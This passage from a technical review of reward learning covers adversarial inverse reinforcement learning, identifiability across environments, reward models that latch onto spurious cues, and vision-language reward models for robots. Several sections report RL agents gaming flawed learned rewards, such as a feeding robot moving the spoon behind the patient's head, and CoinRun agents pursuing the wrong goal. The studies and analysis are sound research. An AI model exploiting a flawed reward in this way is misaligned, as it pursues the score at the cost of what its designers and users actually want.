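Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method that Fu and colleagues introduced, restricts the reward. It trains a policy π to imitate the expert alongside a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability that a given step came from the expert and not from the policy:

D(s, a, s′) = e^f / (e^f + π(a | s)), with f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

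The network g is the reward, and h is a potential that can absorb any shaping. In each round, the policy generates behaviour, the discriminator learns to tell it from the expert's, and the policy then trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D) to become harder to distinguish from the expert. After the final round, the researcher discards h and uses g to train agents in new environments. Because g receives only the state, it cannot reward an action for where that action used to lead.

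This restriction is not enough by itself. In the two-room example the reward already depended only on the room, and it still failed. Fu and colleagues also need a condition on the dynamics, which they call decomposability. Any other state-only reward r′ that fits the expert must have the form

r′(s) = r(s) + γE[Φ(s′) | s, a] − Φ(s)

for every action a. Nothing else in this equation depends on the action, so the expected potential of the next state can't either. If two actions lead from s to two different states with certainty, those states must have the same potential. If enough pairs of actions link all the states in this way, the potential is the same everywhere and r′ differs from r only by a constant.

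The two-room example fails this test because the agent can only go one way from A, so nothing links A to G. Adding an action for staying put would fix this. An expert who liked A would then stay there and keep collecting its reward, so an expert who moves on to G must want something else. According to Fu and colleagues, an environment meets the condition if the agent can stay put in every state and can eventually get from any state to any other.

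The proof also assumes that the true reward depends only on the state. For example, if a driver cares about fuel as well as the destination, and the state does not include fuel use, no function of the state can represent the driver's goal.

In small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. Fu and colleagues also tested it on larger tasks where the dynamics changed, including a maze with a new layout and a simulated four-legged robot that was partly disabled. Agents trained on the state-only reward behaved optimally or nearly optimally. GAIL, an imitation method that does not recover a reward, did about as well as AIRL when the environment stayed the same but failed to adapt to the new environments.

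Other researchers have since reported poor transfer with AIRL. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, blame the learning algorithms used with it. They tested five transfers, including the original maze and robot tasks, two harder mazes and a robot whose legs had doubled in length. Transfer worked best when they inferred the reward with PPO, which learns only from the current policy's behaviour, and then trained the new agent with SAC, which reuses old experience. These agents came close to agents trained on the true reward. Transfer was poor when they inferred the reward with SAC.

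Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for optimism. They and *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replace decomposability with the condition

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1.

Here |S| is the number of states, P is the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy, and I is the identity matrix. To find out how often the condition holds when P is unknown, Zhang and colleagues treat each row of P as random, with every possible set of probabilities equally likely. They prove that in large state spaces, one singular value of P − I is 0 and the others are almost certainly close to 1, so the condition holds with high probability. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states were consistent with this, even with some obstacles added.

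However, the rank condition does not guarantee transfer. Suppose that in world 1, the agent returns to the start after reaching G or B, and the expert sometimes picks B. Every state can then be reached from every other, so the rank is |S| − 1. But a reward of 0.9 for A fits the expert exactly as well as a reward of 1 for G, and still sends the agent to the wrong room when A and B swap roles. The proof averages the equation for r′ over the expert's actions, and so drops the requirement that it hold for each action separately.

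Rewards may well transfer between large random environments for a different reason. If each action leads to its own random spread of next states, almost no potential other than a constant has the same expected value under every action. But an action in a maze usually leads to one of a few neighbouring cells, so a random transition matrix is a poor model of a maze. The experiments are better evidence for AIRL than this theorem is.

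### Observing experts in two environments

The other approach is to observe the same goal under different dynamics, as in the two-room example. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) showed that if an experimenter can present any environment to the expert, a few are enough to remove the ambiguity that matters. If only some environments are available, choosing among them greedily reveals approximately as much about the reward as any choice of the same number could.

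Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, 2021) proved that observing entropy-regularised experts in two environments with different dynamics or discount factors can be enough to identify the reward, even when it depends on actions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) found the exact condition under which two environments are enough.

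Let U_P be the set of all changes to the reward that have no effect on the expert's behaviour under dynamics P. These are the changes of the form Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′) | s, a]. Observing an expert under P determines the reward except for an unknown member of U_P. Observing a second expert under different dynamics leaves only the changes that belong to both sets. Adding a constant to every reward always belongs to both, but it is harmless in tasks that never end. Nothing else belongs to both if and only if

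rank[E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1.

The matrix E copies each state's number to all of that state's actions, while P⁰ and P¹ average these numbers over possible next states. Each block has |S| columns, which generate all the reward changes that cannot be detected from one expert's behaviour. Together the blocks have 2|S| columns, and their rank is 2|S| − 1 when the only changes both can generate are constants.

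The reward remains ambiguous when a change to it counts as shaping, in the sense used in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in both environments. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions for three experts and for two experts who face the same dynamics but discount the future differently.

### How different the environments need to be

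The rank condition assumes that the observer knows each expert's policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* how misleading the condition can be when the observer has only a finite number of demonstrations.

Their example has two states and two actions, and the expert wants to be in state 1. In the first environment, actions make no difference, so the expert chooses at random whatever the reward is. In the second, actions also make no difference, except that one action in state 0 changes the next state's probabilities by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero. But if β is tiny, a reward with the wrong sign, which penalises state 1, fits the expert's behaviour in both environments almost perfectly. In a third environment, where the agent can choose whether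 to stay in state 1, an agent trained on the inferred reward tends to leave.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank condition with principal angles. Two flat sheets that meet along a line can cross at a right angle or be nearly parallel, and principal angles extend this idea to spaces with more dimensions. Here the sheets are U_(P⁰) and U_(P¹). The first angle is the smallest between any direction in one and any direction in the other:

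cos θ₁ = max ⟨v, w⟩, over unit vectors v in U_(P⁰) and w in U_(P¹).

Later angles are defined in the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The first angle is always zero because both sets contain the constants. The second, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds, and a larger θ₂ means the condition holds by a wider margin.

With imperfect data, each expert's behaviour confines the reward to a slab around one sheet, and the true reward lies where the slabs overlap. The closer the sheets are to parallel, the longer this overlap is, and the further the inferred reward may be from the true one.

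Their main theorem turns this picture into a bound. Suppose both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the inferred reward. Then in any environment with the same states and actions, an agent trained on that reward comes within ε of the best return under the true one, where

ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)).

The constants η and σ depend on the form of the randomness bonus and on the problem. If θ₂ falls from 60° to 6°, sin²(θ₂/2) falls from 0.25 to 0.0027, so the same quality of fit gives a bound about 91 times as large.

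The other theorem covers an expert observed in only one environment, P⁰. The inferred reward then transfers to another environment P with an error of at most

ε_P = (2/η) max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin² θ_max(P⁰, P)}.

θ_max is the largest principal angle and D is the greatest distance between two candidate rewards. So a reward from one environment transfers approximately if the new environment is similar enough. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the rewards and do not let them depend on the next state. For example, a low enough limit would prevent the reward for slipping on a nearly dry floor from growing to 199.

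The constants are a serious practical problem. For the usual entropy regularisation, the bound for two experts includes the factor |A|^(2 + 1/(1 − γ)), where |A| is the number of actions. With four actions and γ = 0.9, this factor alone is about 17 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large, and don't know how far they could be reduced. The bound also gets worse as the expert becomes less random, since an expert who almost never makes mistakes reveals little about how bad those mistakes would be.

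The angles predicted transfer in a small test on a grid world where wind could push the agent one cell further. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and the probability of being pushed ranged from 1% to 100%. Raising this probability made the two experts' environments more different and increased θ₂. The inferred reward also became more accurate and transferred better, both to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid where the actions had changed places.

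### Choosing where to observe the expert

Collecting demonstrations often takes a lot of work, while changing the environment may take little. A robotics laboratory, for example, can change an object's weight or friction in minutes but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore let the algorithm choose an environment from a fixed set for each batch of demonstrations.

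The method starts with a warm-up that uses each environment in turn until the reward estimate is reliable enough to guide the choice. It then picks the environment P with the largest information gain,

g_k(P) = ‖H_k^(−1/2) H_P H_k^(−1/2)‖.

The matrix H_P measures how strongly the expert's behaviour in P responds to a small change in each part of the reward, and H_k is the sum of these matrices over the k batches collected so far. The gain is high when behaviour in environment P depends on parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations have left uncertain. The current reward estimate is also likely to transfer worst to such environments.

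Villin and colleagues prove that after n batches, the worst loss across the available environments is at most of order 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. If most environments are redundant, an observer who keeps cycling through them all learns little from most demonstrations.

For an environment outside the set, the bound has a second term, which depends on how much the best behaviour there relies on parts of the reward that cannot be inferred from any of the available environments. Reducing this term requires a better set of environments, not more demonstrations. If world 1 were the only one available, no number of demonstrations would be enough to tell whether the expert wanted A or G.

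In one experiment, the researchers generated sets of 10 random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. After 100 demonstrations, they tested each method on 1,000 new environments. The table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100, for training sets whose environments were all about equally different from one another and for sets where some were much more alike than others.

| Method | Equally different | Unevenly different |
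|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for choosing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert's policy in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Choosing environments actively helped most when the sets were uneven. The last two rows show that when the expert demonstrated in only one environment, copying the policy led to smaller losses than inferring a reward and training on it. Contrary to the usual argument, the reward transferred worse than the policy, presumably because the inferred reward partly encoded the old dynamics.

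Villin and colleagues also used sets of 100 small mazes with three goals of different value. Active choice without the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling through the mazes achieved with 100. Their headline figure of up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result, but their proof covers only the version with the warm-up, which took about 60 demonstrations to catch up. They conclude that the warm-up is longer than necessary.

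The algorithm often picked mazes that had no solution. When walls cut off every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that it doesn't prefer any ordinary cell to another. In the two-room example, the same method would reveal that r(A) and r(B) are equal.

People can give other kinds of feedback too. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, by Larian and colleagues, compares demonstrations with three alternatives: choosing the better of two attempts, correcting an attempt, and stopping one early. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features, with weights w. In the idealised case of a person who never errs, each piece of feedback gives one or more constraints of the form

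w · (f⁺ − f⁻) ≥ 0,

where f⁺ and f⁻ are the discounted totals of the features along the better and the worse course of behaviour. The inequalities from worlds 1 and 2 are constraints of this kind. The fewer weights satisfy all the constraints, the less ambiguous the reward.

With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the weights most, because each one shows that the expert's behaviour is at least as good as many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them most, because they can rank any two behaviours, including two bad ones. But a person can compare only behaviours that are possible in the environment. World 1 has no route through B to G, so nobody can compare that route with stopping at A.

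Larian and colleagues therefore first choose environments whose constraints complement each other, then choose low-effort feedback within them. In new environments, rewards taught this way had substantially smaller losses than rewards taught by spreading the same budget evenly. Their setting is machine teaching, in which the teacher already knows the target reward and picks examples to convey it, whereas Villin and colleagues' algorithm must select its queries without access to that reward.

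### What the guarantees assume

All the results for several environments require the environments to share the same states and actions. In a windy grid, for example, the wind can change direction, but the cells and the expert's reward for each cell must stay the same. A reward inferred for one robot's joint angles is undefined for a robot with more joints. Transfer to "any dynamics" in these theorems therefore means transfer to any transition probabilities over the same states and actions.

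Someone also has to decide what the reward can depend on. Villin et al. and Larian et al. assume it is a weighted sum of known features. If an expert avoids wet floors but no feature records whether a floor is wet, the method can't find weights that express this preference. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour can instead assign a separate reward to each state-action pair, but this is practical only in small, finite environments, and all their experiments used grids.

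The expert must also be close to optimal in every environment used. This is hard to satisfy because the method works best with very different environments, and a driver who is excellent on dry roads may be a beginner on ice. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend their theorems to imperfect experts, as do Villin and colleagues, but both extensions add an error that depends on how far from optimal the expert is.

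Mistakes about how the expert behaves are harder to deal with. Skalse and Abate prove that if an algorithm assumes an optimal expert, no departure from that assumption is safe. If it assumes an entropy-regularised expert, it can be wrong about how random the expert is and still rank policies correctly, but no other error about the expert's behaviour is safe. These models describe people poorly. For example, people seem to discount the future hyperbolically, whereas the standard models use a constant discount factor γ.

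The inferred reward also depends on what the algorithm assumes the expert believed about the dynamics. Skalse and Abate show that if the algorithm assumes dynamics even slightly different from those the expert planned for, the inferred reward may have the wrong optimal policies in any environment, including the original one. If an expert takes the long way round because they wrongly believe a bridge is closed, the algorithm may infer that they dislike the bridge. An agent trained on that reward will avoid the bridge in new environments too.

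## What do trained reward networks learn in place of the intended goal?

A reward network can learn the wrong goal even when its training data include the true reward for every step, so the problem isn't limited to algorithms that must infer an expert's reasons from behavior alone. If some other feature of the data always accompanies the goal, a network that responds to that feature fits the data equally well. Researchers can detect this error in simulated environments, where they know the true reward. Here, "universal" means only that the learned reward stays correct for the same goal in situations its training data did not cover.

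### Rewarding the absence of a goal

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) provides an early demonstration. Its grid world is an 11 × 11 greyscale image in which the agent receives a reward of 1 for moving onto a goal block and 0 otherwise. In each episode, the block appears at random in either the top left or bottom right corner. The network was given the images before and after each move of an expert policy and trained to predict the true reward, which gives it more information than people's comparisons would.

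The correct rule uses the first image to locate the goal and the second to check whether the agent now covers it. To see which pixels the network used, the researchers computed a saliency map, the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. The output was sensitive almost entirely to pixels in the second image. They guessed that the network had learned a simpler rule, which outputs 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 otherwise. The two rules always agree in training because the block disappears exactly when the agent covers it.

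Tests on hand-made images supported the guess. The network gave almost 1 instead of 0 when there was no goal block, and almost 0 instead of 1 when there were two and the agent was on one of them. Its output was a large negative number when there were many.

The wrong rule sometimes still produced the right behaviour. In a new world with goals in both corners, the network gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 otherwise. Reaching a goal still raised the learned reward, and agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues predict that the learned reward would fail if the world contained an object that removes every goal block when the agent touches it. An agent maximising the learned reward would head for that object and earn no true reward. They did not run this test, but the prediction follows from how the network responded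 to the hand-made images.

They also trained reward networks on two Atari games, where the true reward is 1 for scoring, and blurred one part of the screen at a time to see how much the output changed. The network responded most to the ball in Breakout and to the score display in Seaquest. Breakout's display updates one step after the reward, too late to be useful, but Seaquest's updates at once, so the network only had to detect a change in the digits.

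Hiding the display made the Seaquest reward much noisier, but an agent trained on it scored 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. With the display visible, the scores were 712 and 1,746. The learned reward did better relative to the true reward without its main cue. However, hiding the display also nearly halved the score of the agent trained on the true reward, so variation between runs may explain much of this difference. A saliency map can show what a network responds to, but it doesn't reliably predict whether an agent trained on the network will fail.

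### Rewarding the passage of time

Rankings give a network less information than true rewards do. *Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning*, a 2020 project by Makiievskyi, Zhou and Chiswick at the AI Safety Camp for early-career researchers, tested a ranking-based method called T-REX on four video games with procedurally generated levels. T-REX takes ranked demonstrations and trains a network to give the better ones more total reward. To get more training pairs, it cuts the demonstrations into short snippets. Each snippet inherits its demonstration's rank, which makes some labels wrong.

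For each game, the team recorded 2,000 demonstrations on 2,000 different levels, using agents from random points in their training so that quality varied. They set aside 500 for testing and trained reward networks on between 9 and 1,000 of the other 1,500. The networks were fairly accurate at picking the better of two snippets. But the correlation between their outputs and the true reward was erratic and sometimes strongly negative, and agents trained on those outputs in exploratory runs did very badly.

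Plots of the predictions showed a U shape. The networks gave negative reward early in a demonstration and gradually higher reward later, regardless of what was happening in the game. A rule that favoured later moments could explain most of the accuracy, since better players often survive longer. The team suspected that the networks used the background images to track elapsed time, but had not tested this.

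Training on the true reward of each snippet helped a lot, but the network still never learned the penalties in Fruitbot, where the player gains points for fruit and loses them for other items. Trained agents may have hit the wrong items too rarely, though the team doubted this because they had included poor demonstrations and adding more did not help. The result is a useful example of what to look for, but it is weak evidence about the method because the team left the project unfinished, with planned checks still to do, and could not rule out a mistake in their code.

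### Accurate about comparisons, wrong about behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, made the first systematic study of the problem for rewards learned from comparisons. They used the standard model, in which the probability that a person prefers attempt B to attempt A is

P(B preferred to A) = e^(r(B)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))),

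where r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of the two attempts. A simulated judge who knew the true reward labelled 52,326 pairs for each of three robot tasks: reaching a point, feeding a patient and scratching an itch. The researchers then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
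|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the failing agent above the successful one. The failing agent was doing what it was rewarded for, so poor training of the agents does not explain the gap.

The feeding robot's learned reward used the signed distance between the spoon and the patient's mouth, when it should have used the absolute distance. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in metres, negative if the spoon is behind it. The true reward includes a term like −|d|. Nearly all the training attempts approached from the front, where d is positive and −d equals −|d|. But 30 cm behind the mouth, −|d| is −0.3 and −d is +0.3, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, high joint speeds were weakly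 correlated with high reward in the training data, and the robot folded its arm and spun.

Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching robot. It could not fix the feeding robot, because the misleading cue there was an input the reward needs. Hiding the food, a relevant input, from the reward network cut feeding success from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the mouth. An agent that also could not observe the food but was trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time.

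### How a small error becomes a large loss

A learned reward can be accurate on average over the training data, but an agent that maximises it will seek out the cases where it is too high. Suppose a robot should put a cup on a table. In the training data it does so half the time (true reward 1), does nothing 49.9% of the time (true reward 0), and drops the cup behind the table 0.1% of the time (also 0). The learned reward is correct for the first two outcomes but gives 2 for a drop. Its mean squared error is only 0.001 × 2² = 0.004, yet an agent that maximises it will drop the cup behind the table.

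Designers often limit how far an agent may move from its original behaviour. With the usual penalty, the best policy is

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) e^(r(x)/β),

where π₀(x) is the original probability of behaviour x and r is the learned reward. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and harder optimisation. In the example:

| Optimisation | Cup on table | Cup dropped | Average learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 0.1% | 0.50 |
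| β = 1 | 72.9% | 0.4% | 0.74 |
| β = 0.2 | 76.7% | 22.8% | 1.22 |
| β = 0.1 | 2.2% | 97.8% | 1.98 |

The share of cups on the table is also the average true reward, which rises and then collapses while the learned reward keeps improving. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible return. That return is 1 here, so at β = 0.1 the regret is 0.98, despite the error of 0.004. If the data had contained no drops, the measured error would have been zero, but an agent free to explore could still have discovered drops.

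Fluri and colleagues proved in 2025 that low training error does not guarantee low regret. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a concern about how researchers evaluate reward models. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion for a two-layer network in an idealised setting. Lowering β lets the policy concentrate on high rewards but also magnifies the network's errors, so the paper's bounds support only a limited range of β.

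Luo and colleagues show that the problem persists in large pretrained reward models. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and trained it on scores from Robometer, a reward model that compares camera images with an instruction. Before training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the upper one in 14.1%. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points.

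| Training reward | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's own record of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The success rate alone would not have revealed a problem with any of the three. Robometer's overall accuracy would not have revealed one either, since it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But most failures hardly moved anything, which made them easy to score low. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, little better than chance.

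The formula for π explains why both outcomes grew. When optimisation is weak, a behaviour becomes more common if its average score exceeds the average of the behaviours it can replace. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so successes and wrong-drawer failures both replaced other failures. Wrong-drawer failures could therefore increase without scoring higher than successes.

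### Training a new agent on a finished reward

Many reward-learning methods update the reward and the agent together. The agent acts, people compare its attempts, the network learns from the comparisons, and the agent trains on the new reward. Researchers usually report how well that agent does. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues argue in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) that the agent's performance is not enough to show that the method has learned a reward. They froze the finished reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

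McKinney and colleagues ran their main test on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with 2,000 comparisons from a simulated judge. They varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million steps in total to 8 million. With more training, the first agent performed better, but new agents trained on the learned reward performed worse. In the 8-million-step runs, most comparisons showed good running. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward network therefore learned little about the clumsy behaviour every new agent starts with.

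Reward networks can also fail where they have little training data. In a second test, the agent should stay in the inside half of a 20 × 20 grid, which a narrow gap joins to the outside half. The first agent rarely went outside, so the data barely constrained the reward there, and some networks gave high rewards to outside cells by accident. Some new agents did substantially better than the first, but almost as many did substantially worse and earned almost nothing. Averaging five networks removed these failures without much effect on the first agent. For example, if the best inside cell is worth 10, and one of the five networks gives an outside cell 20 while the rest give it 0, that cell's average is only 4, so the agent has no reason to leave.

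These were simple tasks, and longer training did no such harm in another small grid. Results were more encouraging in the later *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which corrects a flawed reward using people's feedback, then trains new agents on the result. The new agents did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance got worse when they trained for much longer than the agents used during the repair, so a reward that is good enough for one amount of optimisation can apparently fail under more.

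### When the reward is right and the agent is wrong

An agent can also pursue the wrong aim even when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward, as the designers intended. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation.

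The two failures leave different evidence. A feeding robot behind the patient's head earns a high learned reward but a low true one, while a CoinRun agent that misses the coin scores badly on the same reward that trained it. The remedies also differ. Further training with the same reward on levels with moved coins would correct the CoinRun agent, but further training on the feeding robot's learned reward would continue to reinforce the wrong behavior.

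Even a reward that was correct everywhere would therefore not make a trained agent safe in a new environment unless the agent had learned the goal that the reward specifies. Langosco and colleagues found that two parts of the same agent had learned different goals. The network that estimated future reward gave high values to the wall at the end of the level, with or without a coin. When the researchers made the wall passable, the network that chose actions steered the agent straight through in all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall.

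### Would more varied training data cure it?

Too little variety in the training data may explain all these results, and there is good evidence for this explanation. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. If some feeding attempts had come from behind the patient's head, the signed distance would no longer have fitted the data.

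But the variety has to separate the intended goal from whatever usually accompanies it. CoinRun's levels already differed in layout, obstacles and enemies, but the coin was always by the wall. Tien and colleagues' scratching robot still failed after they increased the data, enlarged the network and removed irrelevant inputs. It improved sharply only when they added an input that recorded whether a scratch had happened.

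The share of training environments that must distinguish the intended goal from a similar one depends on the task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in one corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner until about 10% of mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In a second task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, it was enough for about 1% of mazes to have the cheese off the dish. If only 0.5% of mazes have the cheese away from the corner and each maze is worth at most 1, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.005 on average, which may be too little for training to correct.

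They propose training more often on mazes with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese has moved, so it trains on those mazes more often. They prove that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralisation within the set of available mazes. In the corner task, the practical versions worked when 1% of the mazes were informative, while ordinary training failed. In a harder task with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly.

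This remedy assumes that the reward is reliable in the rare, informative cases. That assumption is reasonable for goal misgeneralisation, where the reward is correct by definition. But a learned reward is least reliable in these rare cases, so someone has to find and label them.

An algorithm can help choose what people label. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks with planted misleading cues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. Successful agents stop at the goal, so calm water is correlated with success, even though stopping anywhere calms it. Their method picks the attempt whose rank would be most informative to the network, then collects comparisons until it can insert that attempt into a complete ranking. In a task with lava, it raised the average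 return from 8.70 to 17.65. However, all methods did badly at finding the right door, and two earlier ways of choosing comparisons were often not statistically better than the standard method of learning from comparisons.

People can also say why they prefer something. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who always prefers the large red box to the small blue one. The comparisons alone don't show whether size or colour matters, but the stated reason "because it picks up the large box" shows that size does. The method splits the network's representation of each attempt into a part that matches the stated reason and a remainder, and trains the network to predict the preference from the first part. This made the reward up to 1.5 times as accurate as other methods when the test conditions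 changed, though it works only for reasons that people think to give.

Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on failures in which the agent performs the right action on the wrong object. They also propose checking a reward model before using it to train an agent, by running the agent's initial policy, labelling the outcomes, and seeing whether the model scores the suspected failure above the behaviours that failure could replace. The check gave the right answer in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction beforehand. In one study, a robot had to stack a red cube while ignoring a similar one, and training with Robometer as the reward model raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. When the two cubes swapped places, training with the same reward model eliminated wrong stacks. A pass therefore applies only to the policy and scene tested, and to the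 failure that someone thought to label.

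## Can one reward model score any robot on any task?

Robometer, the reward model in Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment, takes the goal as an input. Its developers and several other groups hope that one such network can replace the separate rewards people now build for each robot and task. "Universal" here means that the model transfers across tasks, robot bodies, cameras and rooms.

### From a video and a sentence to a score

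These reward models start from a vision-language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of images and text that can answer questions about pictures. Developers train it further to take a video of the robot and an instruction such as "place the mug in the sink", and to output a number for how far the task has progressed or whether it has succeeded. As with MineCLIP, specifying a new task then requires only a new instruction.

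The main obstacle is a shortage of failures. Most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations, and a network trained only on successes can fit its data by giving every video the top score. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turned successes into failures by changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot gets 5 out of 5 for its original instruction, 1 for "clean the pot on the stove", and partial credit for putting the pepper on a shelf, because the robot did move the pepper. They also cut successful videos short. With attempts that people had scored, this gave them 45,072 training examples, on which they trained two models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

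The RoboReward benchmark contains 2,831 attempts by 14 types of robot, with task descriptions that don't appear in the training data. Across 22 models, the larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error, 0.665 points on the five-point scale. GPT-5 mini came next with 0.691, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, had 0.906. But no model was accurate on every robot and dataset. RoboReward's error was 1.394 on one two-armed robot, and GPT-5's ranged from 0.283 to 1.366 between datasets.

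Without the manufactured failures, the smaller model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. Its error hardly changed on the part of the benchmark with real failures from a single robot platform, which was also in its training data. Learning from one robot's failures was apparently not enough for the model to recognize failures on other robots.

Lee and colleagues then used the larger model to train a real robot arm on two tasks in unfamiliar settings. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

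| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person judging each attempt | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward was useful without any further training. It did worse than human judgement, though by only two trials on the drawer task. The experiment did not include a hand-written reward function.

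### How Robometer learns from comparisons

RoboReward gives one score per video. Robometer, which Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) introduced in *ROBOMETER*, gives one for every frame. For an expert demonstration with T frames, the label for frame t is simply

p_t = t/T.

If a demonstration has eight frames, the labels rise from 0.125 to 1 in equal steps. This rule doesn't suit a failed attempt, where the robot may get halfway and then drop the object. Asking people to label every frame of every failure would be expensive, so Liang and colleagues had the network compare whole attempts instead. People can often tell which of two videos is better even when they can't say how much progress each one shows.

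They created these comparisons automatically, in three ways:

- They paired a success with a failure, or more progress with less, on the same instruction.
- They paired videos of two different tasks and chose one of the instructions. The video that matches it should win, and the other gets a progress label of 0 throughout.
- They played part of a successful video backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work. The original should win, and the progress labels fall during the reversed part.

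Training minimises the sum of the network's errors in predicting progress, which video is better, and whether the task is complete. The network always receives the same number of frames from each video, so it can't use length as a sign of quality. Each progress estimate depends only on the current and earlier frames, so the network can score a robot while the robot is still moving.

Robometer's training set contains over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, along with human videos, simulations and many failures. For the main test, the researchers recorded 976 new trajectories at three institutions, using six types of body, including human hands. Three of the six were absent from the training data. The researchers measured how well the final scores ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts, using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in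 the wrong order. Robometer reached 0.64, which would mean 82% of pairs were in the right order if there were no ties. The better RoboReward model reached 0.50. When trained on RoboReward's data, Robometer still reached 0.55, so its larger dataset explains only part of its lead.

Robometer also worked well for training real robots. Within 45 minutes, a policy's success rate rose from 20% to 85% on a single-stage task, compared with 55% using RoboReward. On a two-stage task it rose from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward brought no improvement. RoboReward often gave the maximum score to unrelated actions, such as picking up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Luo and colleagues' results show that Robometer can make the same kind of error.

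### Testing the claims on new robots and rooms

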